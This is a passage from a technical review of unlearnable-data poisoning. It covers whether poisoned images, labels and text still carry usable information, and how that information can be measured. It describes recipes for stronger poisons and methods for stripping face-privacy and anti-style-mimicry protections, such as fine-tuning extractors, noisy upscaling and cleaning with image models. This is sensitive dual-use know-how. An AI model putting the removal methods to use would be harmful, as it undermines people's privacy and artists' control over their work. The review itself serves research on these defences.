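$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\qquad i\neq j$$

The right-hand part represents the trainer, who trains the network to label frog pictures carrying the frog perturbation as "frog". The left-hand part represents the owner, who adds the truck perturbation to a frog picture and adjusts it until the network predicts "truck". This turns the swapped-perturbation test from earlier sections into an objective. To succeed, the perturbation must override whatever the network has already learned about frogs.

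In practice, the method alternates between the two parts, looking one training step ahead each time. It starts with the wrong class that the network scores highest, moves on to random classes, and ends with the class scored lowest. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 23.68% accuracy when only the first stage was used and 14.40% when all three were used.

BAIT also works on pretrained weights other than those used to make its noise. Li and colleagues made the noise with an ImageNet network, and it limited accuracy to 20.58% for a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 9.75% for one pretrained on SVHN.

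Wang and colleagues' poison, shallow semantic camouflage, tries to get past the early layers by resembling what those layers normally respond to. The owner trains a source network $f'$ on the perturbed pictures with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f'(x+\delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|G\big(g_s(x+\delta)\big)-G\big(g_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|_F^2$$

where $g_s$ is the early part of the source network and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the early part of a fixed pretrained network. The matrix $G$ records how strongly each pair of channels responds together, which is a rough description of texture. The second term makes the source network's early layers treat poisoned pictures as a pretrained network treats clean ones. The owner then adjusts the perturbation to lower the classification loss of this source network, which it can do only if it gets through those layers.

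On CIFAR-10 with early layers frozen, this poison held accuracy to 32.96% with ImageNet pretraining, 22.68% with Tiny-ImageNet and 38.27% with CIFAR-100. The best of seven older poisons held it only to 46.88%, 32.75% and 49.82%. The new poison is a clear improvement, but the networks still scored two to four times chance. When Wang and colleagues used their most strongly filtered pretraining, accuracy rose to 55.29%.

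Neither result shows that the poisoned pictures have lost their content. Li and colleagues compressed the BAIT pictures with JPEG before fine-tuning, and accuracy rose from 14.40% to 68.08% at the strongest setting, but only to 27.48% at the next-strongest. Clean pictures compressed at the strongest setting gave 73.95%. Compression can't add information, so what the network used must already have been in the poisoned pictures or in its pretrained weights. BAIT also gives every picture of a class the same perturbation, so orthogonal projection, which worked well on other class-wise poisons, is an obvious method to try.

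### Learning features without labels

Contrastive learning avoids the problem of imported information, because it can use the poisoned pictures alone. SimCLR, the best-known version, makes two randomly altered copies of each picture by cropping, flipping, shifting the colours and sometimes removing them. It trains a feature extractor $g$ to give the two copies similar features and to give different pictures different ones. If $\pi$ and $\tau$ are random alterations and $x$ and $z$ are different pictures, training should make both of these quantities small:

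$$\mathcal{A}=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\|_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{U}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(z))\|_2^2}$$

The first, alignment, measures how far apart the two copies are. The second, uniformity, is large when the features of different pictures crowd together. Neither involves a label, so a pattern that identifies the class has no special value in training. The trainer uses labels only afterwards, to fit a linear head to the finished features.

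Ren and colleagues showed that error-minimising noise cut the accuracy of ordinary training from 93.8% to 14.7%, but cut that of SimCLR, which learns features without labels, by only 0.2 points.

Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) ran the most useful experiment for measuring what the poisoned set contains, in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*. They trained ResNet-18 with SimCLR on 16 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and also fitted the classification head to poisoned images, so training used no clean images. The table compares seven of their results with those Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got from last-layer retraining.

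| Poison | SimCLR, head fitted to poisoned pictures | Ordinary training, head fitted to clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable patches | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 89.0% | 39.6% |
| Autoregressive | 88.8% | 58.7% |
| Robust error-minimising | 88.6% | 41.0% |
| Neural tangent | 86.9% | 57.1% |
| One-pixel | 86.7% | 47.7% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 48.4% | 70.0% |

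SimCLR reached 91.3% on clean data, so the first six poisons each lowered its accuracy by less than five points. This is some of the clearest evidence that these poisons leave the information in place, because the training used only the poisoned pictures, their labels and the assumption that cropping a picture or changing its colours doesn't change what it shows. SimCLR learned good features even from error-minimising noise, where last-layer retraining had found almost none, and from the one-pixel shortcut, which defeats adversarial training.

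The head trains on poisoned pictures with their labels but doesn't learn the shortcut, probably because the noise barely changes the features. Wang, Zhu and Gao measured how much alignment and uniformity differed between clean and poisoned pictures. For error-minimising noise, the differences were only 0.05 for alignment and 0.03 for uniformity, so the extractor treats the two kinds of picture almost alike, and a head that works on one works on the other. Across the 16 poisons, larger differences went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.82 for alignment and −0.88 for uniformity.

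Error-maximising noise reverses the pattern, with the worst recovery in this table but the best of any poison in last-layer retraining. This again seems to be because the poisoned pictures contain real features under the wrong labels, which mislead a head fitted to them however the extractor was trained. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, fitted the head to clean pictures instead, and SimCLR then reached 81.5% on error-maximising noise. The experiments differ in their details, but Wang, Zhu and Gao also compared the two kinds of head directly and found that a clean one substantially repairs the damage. So most of the accuracy is lost in the head, as it is with ordinary training.

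### Poisons made for contrastive learning

He and colleagues built the first poison aimed at contrastive learning by letting the noise lower the contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big)$$

The owner alternates between training the extractor and adjusting the noise, and computes the gradients through the random crops and colour changes so that the noise survives them. The resulting shortcut makes the two copies of a picture easy to match, rather than identifying the class, so the extractor can match them without learning what they have in common. After training, the features of two copies of a poisoned picture were almost identical, while those of two copies of a clean picture could be far apart.

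With a head trained on clean pictures, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 44.9%, so the damage this time is in the feature extractor. The comparison by Wang, Zhu and Gao supports this, since clean and poisoned heads do about equally badly for this poison.

Yet the information is still in the pictures, because ordinary training with labels recovers it. Wang, Zhu and Gao trained a ResNet-18 with labels on data containing noise that He and colleagues had designed to poison SimCLR, and it scored 94.5%, one point below clean training. Even SimCLR can recover most of the accuracy it lost. He and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the pixels in each picture and filled them in from the rest with a matrix-completion algorithm, which raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.9% to 85.6%.

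A class-wise version of the noise affects both kinds of training. It reduces ordinary training to about 10% accuracy, but SimCLR still reaches between 60% and 68%. Later poisons try to do better on both. Ren and colleagues' transferable poison adds a term that makes the perturbations linearly separable by class:

$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s perturbations from their centre, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. A small value means tight clusters that lie far apart. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) combines contrastive noise with error-maximising noise instead.

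Both transfer less well than their names suggest. In Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests, noise that Ren and colleagues' method made for SimCLR limited SimCLR to 48.1% accuracy, but BYOL, another contrastive method, reached 79.5%. With the combined noise, SimCLR reached 31.4% and BYOL 61.8%.

Wang, Zhu and Gao make their poisons without contrastive learning, by adding the strong crops and colour changes it uses to the usual recipes for error-minimising and error-maximising noise. Generating the poison takes under three hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 48 hours for He and colleagues' method. The targeted error-maximising version held accuracy to 9.2% under ordinary training and to between 39.1% and 43.3% under four contrastive methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the error-minimising version kept accuracy at or below 7.5% under all five methods, compared with 61.8% to 77.8% on clean data.

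These poisons are the hardest so far for a trainer who tries both kinds of learning, but simple image processing defeats them. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression followed by ordinary training gave 84.9% accuracy for the error-minimising version and 84.3% for the targeted error-maximising one, without any clean or outside pictures. Wang, Zhu and Gao did not repeat that test on the ImageNet subset, where their poison is strongest.

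## Do the findings hold for poisoned labels, text and image generators?

Nearly all the evidence that poisoned data keep useful information comes from classifiers trained on small photographs with altered pixels. Other poisons change the labels, target face recognition systems that rely on pretrained features, or are meant to stop an image generator from copying an artist's style. The evidence from these cases also counts against the claim that poisoned data hold nothing useful, but there is much less evidence about what the poisoned networks' features retain.

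### Random labels

The most extreme way to poison labels is to draw each one at random. The pictures don't change, but the labels no longer carry any information about them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks can still fit such a training set perfectly. They memorise the labels, so their predictions on new pictures are no better than chance.

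Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether a network trained on random labels learns anything reusable (*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, 2020). They trained a VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels and gave it a new head. They then trained all its layers on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures, with either correct labels or fresh random ones. They used no data augmentation, because giving a cropped picture the same label as the original is a weak form of supervision. Before the second stage, they also scaled each layer's weights back to their original overall size, because training tends to enlarge the weights and larger weights alone can speed up later learning.

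After training on random labels, the network still learned the second set faster than one starting from random weights. However, when the second set had correct labels, the network's final test accuracy was lower.

The explanation concerns how small patches of a picture vary. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so patches differ a lot in overall brightness and much less in fine checkerboard detail. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ describes this variation. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are the separate directions in which patches vary, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance along each one. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs and starting weights with no preferred direction, the first layer's trained weights vary along the same directions:

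$$\Sigma_x v_i=\sigma_i^2\,v_i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Sigma_w v_i=\tau_i^2\,v_i$$

Here $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the weights and $\tau_i^2$ is their variance along $v_i$. The proof relies on symmetry. Random labels, random starting weights and gradient descent don't favour any direction that the data don't already single out, so on average the trained weights can't either. The network has learned something about how pictures vary without any information about their classes.

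Maennel and colleagues also found close alignment on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are not Gaussian. In a small convolutional network, random first-layer filters with the same covariance as the learned ones sped up training nearly as much. They then constructed starting weights for a three-layer version from the pictures alone, without any training on random labels. The table shows this network's test accuracy after training on correct labels.

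| Training steps | Ordinary random start | First layer constructed | First two layers | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 56% |

The constructed weights worked as well as layers transferred from a network trained on random labels. Their advantage shrank from nine points after 100 steps to three after 1,000, which again suggests that they mainly speed up training.

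In another setup, which used 50 random classes instead of five, a different scale of starting weights, a slightly lower learning rate and fewer epochs, training on random labels slowed later learning. Because several settings differed, we can't tell from this comparison whether the number of classes caused the slowdown. The later layers had become specialised to the first task. When the second task began, activity in those layers dropped abruptly and only partly recovered, which left the network with less capacity for learning. Making a small network wider reduced the problem. Across many experiments with varied settings, training on random labels often sped up later learning and rarely slowed it.

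These experiments bear on the claim about features less directly than last-layer retraining does, because the second stage changed every layer and the main outcome was how fast the network learned. Maennel and colleagues cite earlier work that used a network's activations as features and located memorisation in its later layers. If that is right, retraining only the last layer could miss what the early layers have learned, which is also a risk with poisoned pixels.

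Unlike a pixel poison, random labels provide no shortcut, so the network has to use the content of individual pictures to memorise the labels. Error-minimising noise offers an easier pattern, which may be why it can leave a network with features no better than random ones.

Poisoning the labels leaves the pictures unchanged, so no experiment is needed to show that the data still hold information. A trainer who suspects the labels can discard them, learn features by contrastive learning, and fit a classifier head to a few correctly labelled pictures.

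### Face photographs

Fowl and colleagues also tested error-maximising noise on photographs of faces. It lowered a classifier's accuracy on the protected people to 8%, half the accuracy with error-minimising noise. The test measured the classifier's predictions, but many face recognition systems compare features from an extractor trained on other people's photographs.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the Fawkes and LowKey tools on a system of this kind. They used FaceScrub, a set of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, and put 70% of each person's pictures in the training set. In each run, one person perturbed all of their training pictures and everyone else left theirs alone. A frozen extractor $g$ turned every picture into features. The system then gave a new, unperturbed photograph $x$ the name attached to the training picture $x'$ with the smallest distance

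$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2$$

They repeated this with 20 different people and averaged the error rates.

With an older extractor called WebFace, the system misidentified the protected person in 55% to 77% of photographs, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues removed this protection by running the same public tools on pictures of 265 other people and fine-tuning the extractor to recognise each of them in both clean and perturbed pictures. The system then misidentified the protected person about as often as it misidentified anyone else.

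A trainer can also wait for a better extractor. MagFace defeated Fawkes, and CLIP defeated LowKey, which still worked against MagFace but caused only 29% error on the original CLIP. Newer models are not automatically resistant, though. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on faces, it became more accurate but lost most of its resistance. They had to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models to get both accuracy and resistance, which cut the error under LowKey to 16%.

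Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that updating Fawkes does little for someone whose older pictures are already online. The updated version caused 100% error on the extractor it targeted when it had perturbed all of a person's pictures, but only 6% when the original version had perturbed half of them. Even one unperturbed picture among a person's training photographs greatly weakened the protection.

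These results are strong evidence against the claim that the poisoned photographs hold no information. The extractor learned about faces in general from other data, but the link between a particular face and its name can come only from that person's training pictures, all of which were perturbed. The system names the person correctly only if the extractor places one of those pictures closer to the new photograph than any picture of the other 529 people. The perturbed pictures must therefore still contain information about who the person is that the newer extractors can use.

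The experiments provide little evidence on whether poisoning produces poor features, because the extractor never trained on the protected person's pictures. They do show that the error depends heavily on how the features are classified. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fitted a linear head to the training pictures instead of using the nearest picture, the error rose from between 73% and 77% to at least 93%, although the extractor was the same. Unlike in last-layer retraining, the new head also learned from the poisoned pictures.

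### Image generators and artists' styles

Someone can imitate an illustrator by fine-tuning a text-to-image model on a few of the illustrator's pictures. Several tools try to prevent this by adding a perturbation to the pictures before the artist publishes them. These tools aim to spoil the new pictures that the model generates in the artist's style, so there is no error rate to measure and researchers have to ask people to judge the results.

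Most of these generators are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers, a denoiser learns to produce such numbers from random noise, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. The best-known protection tool, introduced in *Glaze* (2023), targets the encoder. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it, Glaze picks a target style $T$ that is neither very close to the artist's own nor very far from it. It then makes a version of the picture in that style, $\Omega(x,T)$, and looks for a small perturbation that gives the original similar features:

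$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to a limit on the visible change}$$

where $\Phi$ is a pretrained feature extractor. To a person the picture hardly changes, but a model that trains on it associates the artist's name with another style. This resembles class-targeted error-maximising noise, which puts real features of one class under the label of another. Styborski (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion*, notes that leading poisons for diffusion models largely reuse earlier methods for making adversarial examples.

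Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of these tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. It covered Glaze, a similar tool called Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoiser instead of the encoder. For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated new ones from ten prompts. Five people compared each result with a picture from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. The raters would prefer the imitation made from protected art about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

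Glaze gave weak protection even when the imitator did nothing to remove it. Raters preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Much of the difference apparently arose because they used a standard fine-tuning script with slightly different settings.

The most effective single method for removing the protection was "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to each picture and then runs an upscaling model trained to remove such noise. The median success rate across artists was above 40% for all three tools. That is close to but below the 50% expected without protection, so the tools, or the processing, still had some effect. When raters could choose the best of four removal methods for each prompt, protected art beat unprotected art, though this comparison favours the imitator, who gets four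 attempts against one.

The base model and the upscaler were both trained on huge collections of other pictures, so the style might have come from that training rather than from the protected art. Hönig and colleagues therefore included five historical artists and five contemporary ones about whom the base model had probably learned little. Noisy upscaling had a success rate of 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. If the base model had supplied the style, the historical artists should have been much easier to imitate. Five artists per group are too few to be conclusive, but the similar rates are good evidence that the protected pictures still contained a learnable style.

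In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2, and released version 2.1 with extra protection. It also argued that the added noise destroys fine detail, which the upscaler replaces with guesses, so an imitator who removes more of the protection also loses more of the style. The team expects textured art to degrade most, and art with flat colours or in styles the base model has already learned, such as anime, to degrade least.

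This objection concerns the quality lost in removing the perturbation, and does not imply that the perturbation itself destroyed the style. An imitator could measure that loss by running unprotected art through the same upscaler and comparing the results, much as researchers compare the effects of JPEG compression on clean and poisoned photographs.

The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worthwhile. The Glaze team compares it to anti-virus software, which is useful even though attackers sometimes defeat it, and expects artists to protect their pictures again after each update. Hönig and colleagues reply that an update can't protect copies that have already been downloaded, as is also true of face pictures. Both points are reasonable. A tool that slows imitators may help an artist this year, but it does much less than making the art unlearnable would.

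*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove the perturbations more directly. It used the public tools to create protected pictures and trained a model to recognise the perturbations, which it can then remove. The model identified 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade, a related tool designed to corrupt what a generator learns about a particular concept, and flagged no clean ones. The method depends on the perturbations having patterns that recur from picture to picture, so it somewhat resembles projecting out a class-wise perturbation.

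Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, found that specialised methods may be unnecessary for removing protection from pictures. They gave protected pictures to general image models with a short instruction such as "Denoise the image". In one test, they used photographs of cats protected with Mist. A generator with frozen weights learned a new "word" from five cleaned photographs and then drew more pictures from it. In more than 80% of comparisons, raters judged that the generator depicted a cat better after learning from photographs cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o than from unprotected photographs. They also strongly preferred the results from unprotected photographs to those from photographs cleaned by LightShed, which suggests that LightShed had not removed Mist effectively.

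This is weak evidence about what the protected pictures contain. If the cleaned pictures lead to better cats than the originals do, GPT-4o has probably added something. The generator had also already learned what cats look like. The raters showed no significant preference between clean pictures and uncleaned Mist-protected ones, so the protection may have had little effect to remove in this test. An unfamiliar artist's style would be a harder and more informative test. Pleimling and colleagues do show that removing a perturbation no longer takes much skill.

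All these studies evaluate the pictures a generator produces, so they test the equivalent of poor predictions. When processing succeeds on an unfamiliar style, this is also evidence that the data still hold information. The studies do not measure what a generator retains after training on protected art that nobody has cleaned. In the cat test there was little to measure, since only the new word changed. For a fine-tuned generator, the counterpart of last-layer retraining would be to continue training on one or two unprotected pictures by the same artist. If it then learned the style faster than the base model did from the same pictures, it must have gained something useful from the protected ones.

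### Text

In their survey of unlearnable data, Li and colleagues list text, audio and point clouds alongside images. Text differs most from images because it consists of separate words or word fragments, called tokens. A pixel can be made 3% brighter, but the smallest possible change to text is to replace, add or delete a token, which a careful reader can usually see.

The data owner therefore needs a different kind of budget, such as a maximum number of replaced words. If $S(x)$ is the set of texts that stay within this budget and keep the meaning of $x$, the counterpart of error-minimising noise is

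$$\min_{x'\in S(x)}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),\,y)$$

The owner can change an image in small steps along the gradient, but to change text, the owner has to search for an actual word that lies roughly in the gradient's direction. The search grows quickly as more words are replaced. If a sentence has 20 words and each has ten acceptable substitutes, there are 19,000 ways to replace exactly two of them.

A shortcut is still easy to make. Suppose the owner of a set of film reviews adds "moreover" to every positive review and "indeed" to every negative one. A classifier could learn those two words, ignore the rest, and then fail on ordinary reviews. But the reviews would still contain words like "wonderful" and "dull". The trainer can also list the words that go with each label, and a word that appears in every positive review will stand out. Invisible characters or lookalike letters from other alphabets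 would hide the change from readers, but routine text cleaning can remove many of them.

So there is good reason to expect poisoned text to keep its information as long as people can still read it. But this argument rests on how text works, and experiments on images can't settle it or show whether a text classifier trained on poisoned reviews would keep useful features. Last-layer retraining would need almost no changes to test this. A new head would be fitted to a few clean reviews, and the baseline would be an encoder that never saw the poisoned ones.

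Language models are harder to poison in this way because their training data have no separate labels. The model learns to predict each token $x_t$ from the ones before it, and training lowers

$$-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each token is thus the target at one position and part of the input at every later one. Adding "moreover" to a review may help a model predict whether the review is positive, but it barely helps the model predict the hundreds of other words. The model can lower its loss on those only by learning how people write. A shortcut that made all of them easy to predict would have to contain most of the text. The owner could alter many more words, but that would probably spoil the text for human readers too.

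## How can the remaining information be measured, and can a poison be shown to remove it?

A network's low accuracy can't show that a poisoned dataset has lost its information, because another training method might do better. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the remaining information, and others have tried to prove an upper limit on how accurate a model trained on poisoned data can be. Both approaches depend on how "information" is defined, as a very small example shows.

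### A one-bit example

Suppose each picture has a label of 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin. A real feature, which stands for what the picture shows, matches the label in 90% of pictures. The data owner adds a shortcut feature that always equals the label in the training set but is random in clean data.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the real feature reduces the uncertainty to $-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1=0.469$ bits, so the real feature carries 0.531 bits about the label. Someone who already knows the shortcut has no uncertainty left, so the real feature adds 0 bits.

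The poison leaves the real feature unchanged. A learner that ignores the shortcut still gets 90% of clean items right, while one that relies on it gets 50%.

The owner could also tamper with the real feature, either by reversing it so that it matches the label only 10% of the time or by replacing it with a coin flip.

| Real feature in the training set | Bits about the label | Bits once the shortcut is known | Clean accuracy of a learner that ignores the shortcut |
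|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.531 | 0 | 90% |
| Reversed | 0.531 | 0 | 10% |
| Replaced by a coin flip | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Only the coin flip removes information. The one-pixel shortcut resembles the untouched case because it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Error-maximising noise is closer to the reversed case, which a few correctly labelled clean items can repair.

The column of zeros shows how much using the real feature can lower a network's loss once the network relies fully on the shortcut, not how much information the feature contains. Before that point, using the feature can lower the loss by up to 0.531 bits per item, which is one reason a network might learn useful features early in training and then stop.

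### Mutual information and what processing can do to it

The 0.531 bits are the *mutual information* between the real feature and the label. In general,

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Mutual information obeys the *data-processing inequality*. If someone computes $C$ from $B$ without looking at $A$ again, then

$$I(A;C)\le I(A;B)$$

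Let $A$ be the true rule that assigns clean pictures to classes, $B$ the poisoned training set and $C$ a network trained on $B$. By the data processing inequality, compressing the pictures, altering them at random or perturbing them during training can't add information about $A$. Any information about $A$ in $C$, beyond the network's built-in assumptions, must therefore have come from $B$. However, a network can learn nothing about $A$ even when $B$ contains a lot of information about it, so the network's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

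A standard result, Fano's inequality, converts accuracy into bits. If a classifier for $K$ equally common classes has error rate $e$, its answers carry at least

$$\log_2 K-h(e)-e\log_2(K-1)$$

bits about the class, where $h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. The maximum for CIFAR-10 is 3.32 bits. An accuracy of 10% guarantees nothing, while the 6.25% that Fowl and colleagues measured guarantees 0.013 bits. The 92.45% from adversarial training on autoregressive noise guarantees 2.70 bits.

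A good shortcut raises the mutual information between poisoned pictures and their labels, because the owner knows the label when choosing the perturbation and can write it into the picture. In the one-bit example, mutual information rises from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. It is therefore unsuitable for measuring how much information a poison removes.

### Information that a particular learner can use

Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. If the encryption key is public, a computer with unlimited processing power can recover the text, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain one. But a person or an ordinary classifier can't use the encrypted message to predict the label.

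Their alternative counts only what a chosen set of models can extract. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be that set, for example all linear classifiers, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives to label $y$ after seeing $x$. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

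where $\varnothing$ means that the model receives no input. Usable information is thus the improvement in the best achievable loss when the models in $\mathcal{V}$ may look at $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information. Decryption does this for text, and a good feature extractor does it for images by turning pixels into features a linear classifier can use. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the idea to testing datasets, more carefully states that features create no new information and only make existing information easier to use. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that features may contain a lot of information about a label in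 a form too tangled for a simple model to use.

Last-layer retraining closely fits this definition because it estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}(g(X)\to Y)$ on clean data, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of linear heads and $g(X)$ denotes the frozen extractor's features.

By this measure, the untrained network of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had $2.303-2.379=-0.076$ units of usable information, because its new head had a higher loss than guessing every class with equal probability. The true value can't be negative, since Xu and colleagues require $\mathcal{V}$ to include models that ignore their input. The negative estimate must come from fitting the head imperfectly, and the same flaw may affect other rows of that comparison.

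Usable information is much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a set of models that isn't too complex, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Estimators of mutual information are less dependable for high-dimensional data. One popular method can never return more than the logarithm of its batch size, and the variance of another grows exponentially with the mutual information it estimates.

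Poisoning creates a difficulty that the definition wasn't built for, because the trainer picks a model on one distribution and uses it on another. A natural extension scores the model on clean data:

$$T_{\mathcal{V}}=H(Y)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log\hat f[x](y)\big],\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

In the one-bit example, models given only the real feature have $T_{\mathcal{V}}=0.531$ bits. Models given both features learn to rely entirely on the shortcut. On clean data they assign probability 0 to the correct label half the time, so their loss is infinite and $T_{\mathcal{V}}$ is minus infinity.

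Adding models to a set that already allows every constant guess never reduces ordinary usable information about a class label, but here it does. This happens in practice with autoregressive noise, where small fully connected networks outperform ResNet-18. The amount of usable information in a poisoned dataset therefore depends on the models and the training procedure.

*Data Checklist* also describes a conditional version, which measures what an input adds once some other attribute is known. As with the column of zeros, if we condition on a perturbation that is a perfect shortcut, the picture adds zero information even if it is intact.

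### Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

Zhu and colleagues proposed that mutual information explains why poisons work. They measure $I(Z;Z')$, where $Z=g(X)$ are a network's features for a clean picture and $Z'=g(X')$ are its features for the poisoned version of that picture. This quantity does not involve labels. A low value means that the clean features provide little information about the poisoned ones.

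Features have hundreds of dimensions, too many for direct estimation. The procedure therefore takes random one-dimensional slices:

1. Train a network on the poisoned set, and compute $Z$ and $Z'$ for the pictures of one class.
2. Draw a random direction for $Z$ and another for $Z'$, and project each onto its own direction, which leaves one number per picture on each side.
3. Estimate the mutual information between those two numbers from a histogram with 100 bins.
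4. Average over 2,000 pairs of directions, then over the classes.

The table gives the scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after ordinary and after adversarial training.

| Training data | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: score | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 0.712 | 85.10% | 0.704 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 | 85.07% | 0.652 |
| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 0.640 | 84.57% | 0.631 |
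| Robust error-minimising | 22.94% | 0.629 | 85.99% | 0.640 |
| Neural tangent | 23.11% | 0.613 | 84.22% | 0.633 |
| Error-maximising | 11.21% | 0.587 | 82.70% | 0.635 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 0.562 | 84.54% | 0.638 |
| Zhu and colleagues' poison | 9.95% | 0.497 | 70.56% | 0.613 |

With ordinary training, every effective poison scores lower than harmless random noise. Across the poisons, the drop in score has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy. Linear separability, the older explanation, correlates much more weakly with the drop in accuracy, at 0.03 when measured on the perturbations and 0.28 on the poisoned images. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

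Zhu and colleagues also provide evidence from an intervention, in which they modified two older recipes by adding a term that lowers the mutual information. For error-minimising noise, the score fell from 0.640 to 0.534 and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. For error-maximising noise, the score fell from 0.587 to 0.518 and accuracy, which had little room to fall, went from 11.21% to 10.01%.

Their own poison pursues the same goal indirectly, because optimising an estimate of mutual information is unreliable. Within a class,

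$$I(Z;Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z)$$

and for roughly Gaussian features the entropy $H(Z')$ shrinks as the features bunch together. The owner therefore adjusts each perturbation so that the picture's features resemble those of its own class and differ from those of other classes, while retraining a source network along the way. The perturbations take 3.6 hours to make for CIFAR-10. Even at half the usual budget they hold ResNet-18 to 10.49%, and at the full budget they hold it to about 1% on both CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

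This poison is the strongest in the comparison as an attack on ordinary training, but its derivation is less sound. The derivation treats $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as a constant, but halving every poisoned feature lowers $H(Z')$ and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ by the same amount and so does not change the mutual information. Bunching the features together lowers mutual information only when it blurs the differences between pictures, not when it just shrinks them.

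### Does the score describe the data?

The score depends on which network is used to compute it, so it doesn't measure what a poison has removed from the pictures. For a linear classifier, the score compares the pixels themselves. Error-minimising noise, its robust version, the game-theoretic poison and Zhu and colleagues' own poison are then indistinguishable, all scoring between 0.630 and 0.631, against 0.668 for clean data. On the same pictures, ResNet-18 gives scores from 0.640 down to 0.497, and with the 152-layer ResNet the score for Zhu and colleagues' poison falls to 0.434.

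The data-processing inequality accounts for this. Since the features are computed from the pictures,

$$I(g(X);g(X'))\le I(X;X')$$

and a low value on the left places no upper limit on the right. Zhu and colleagues come close to saying so themselves when they explain why their poison barely affects a linear classifier.

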